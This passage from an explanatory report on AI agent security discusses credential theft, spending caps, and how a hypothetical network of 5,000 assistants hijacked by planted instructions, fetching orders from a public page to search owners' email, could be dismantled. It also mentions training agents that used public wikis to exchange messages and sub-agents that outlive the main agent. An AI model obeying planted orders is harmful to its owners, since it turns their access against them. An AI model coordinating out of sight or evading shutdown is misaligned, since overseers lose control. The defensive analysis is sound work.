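| Cap with $30,000 a day unused | Nobody notices | $600,000 | 0% |

The criminal who supplied the reseller Jet Night achieved a rate of roughly $125,000 an hour with stolen keys. A thief who expects a token to expire has good reason to use it as fast as possible.

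Short-lived tokens might have prevented very little at METR. The attacker had added an SSH key, so he could have logged in again to collect each new token for as long as the machine was running. He would have needed to automate this, which isn't difficult. A vault would have stopped him from copying the API key, but he might still have used the model by sending requests through the compromised machine.

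A spending cap limits the loss however the thief got in. It works best for an owner whose own use is small and predictable. If the shop normally spends $5 a day and sets a daily cap of $25, a thief can take at most $420 in three weeks, and the agent will probably stop working on the first day, which alerts the developer. METR's large experiments need a much higher cap, which would let a thief take more.

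### Who could dismantle a network of hijacked agents?

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in 5,000 assistants. Each morning the assistants read new orders from a public web page, then search their owners' email. No network like this has been reported, so nobody has had to shut one down. Four parties could help to do so, but each controls only part of the network.

The web page's host can remove the orders, which would stop all 5,000 assistants from receiving new ones unless the planted text listed a second address. The planted text would remain in their memory, and any standing orders in it would still apply.

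The host also has to notice the page. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was training found that they could edit public wikis, and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. No attacker had hijacked them, but the case shows that agents can use a public site this way. According to Graham Turner, the NCSC wants operators to make their agents easier to identify, for example by labelling the agents' outgoing messages. This would help a host work out whose agents were reading the page.

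A company that both provides the model and runs the assistants is in the best position to find the victims. It could search accounts for the same planted text, remove the text from the assistants' memory and warn the owners. A company that provides only the model could block requests that contain the text, but it couldn't edit files on the owners' computers. Neither company could do anything about agents that run a downloaded model.

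The companies that issued the email tokens could revoke them, which would cut off the assistants' access even if the assistants still obeyed the attacker. The companies would first need a list of the affected accounts, because the attacker's requests come from the right assistants with valid tokens and so look legitimate. After the tokens were revoked, an owner who didn't know about the planted text might reconnect the assistant.

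Only the owner can reach everything: the agent, its memory files, its scheduled tasks and all its credentials. Stopping the main agent may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents started by the main agent can keep running without it, and the NCSC says that an emergency stop may need to cut off network access and the connection to the model. But 5,000 owners won't all read a warning, let alone act on it. When GitGuardian warned organisations about leaked private keys, few replied.

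If the model provider runs the assistants, it should probably act first and share its list of victims with the token issuers. The host should save its access records before it deletes the page, because they may be the only way to find agents that the provider can't see.
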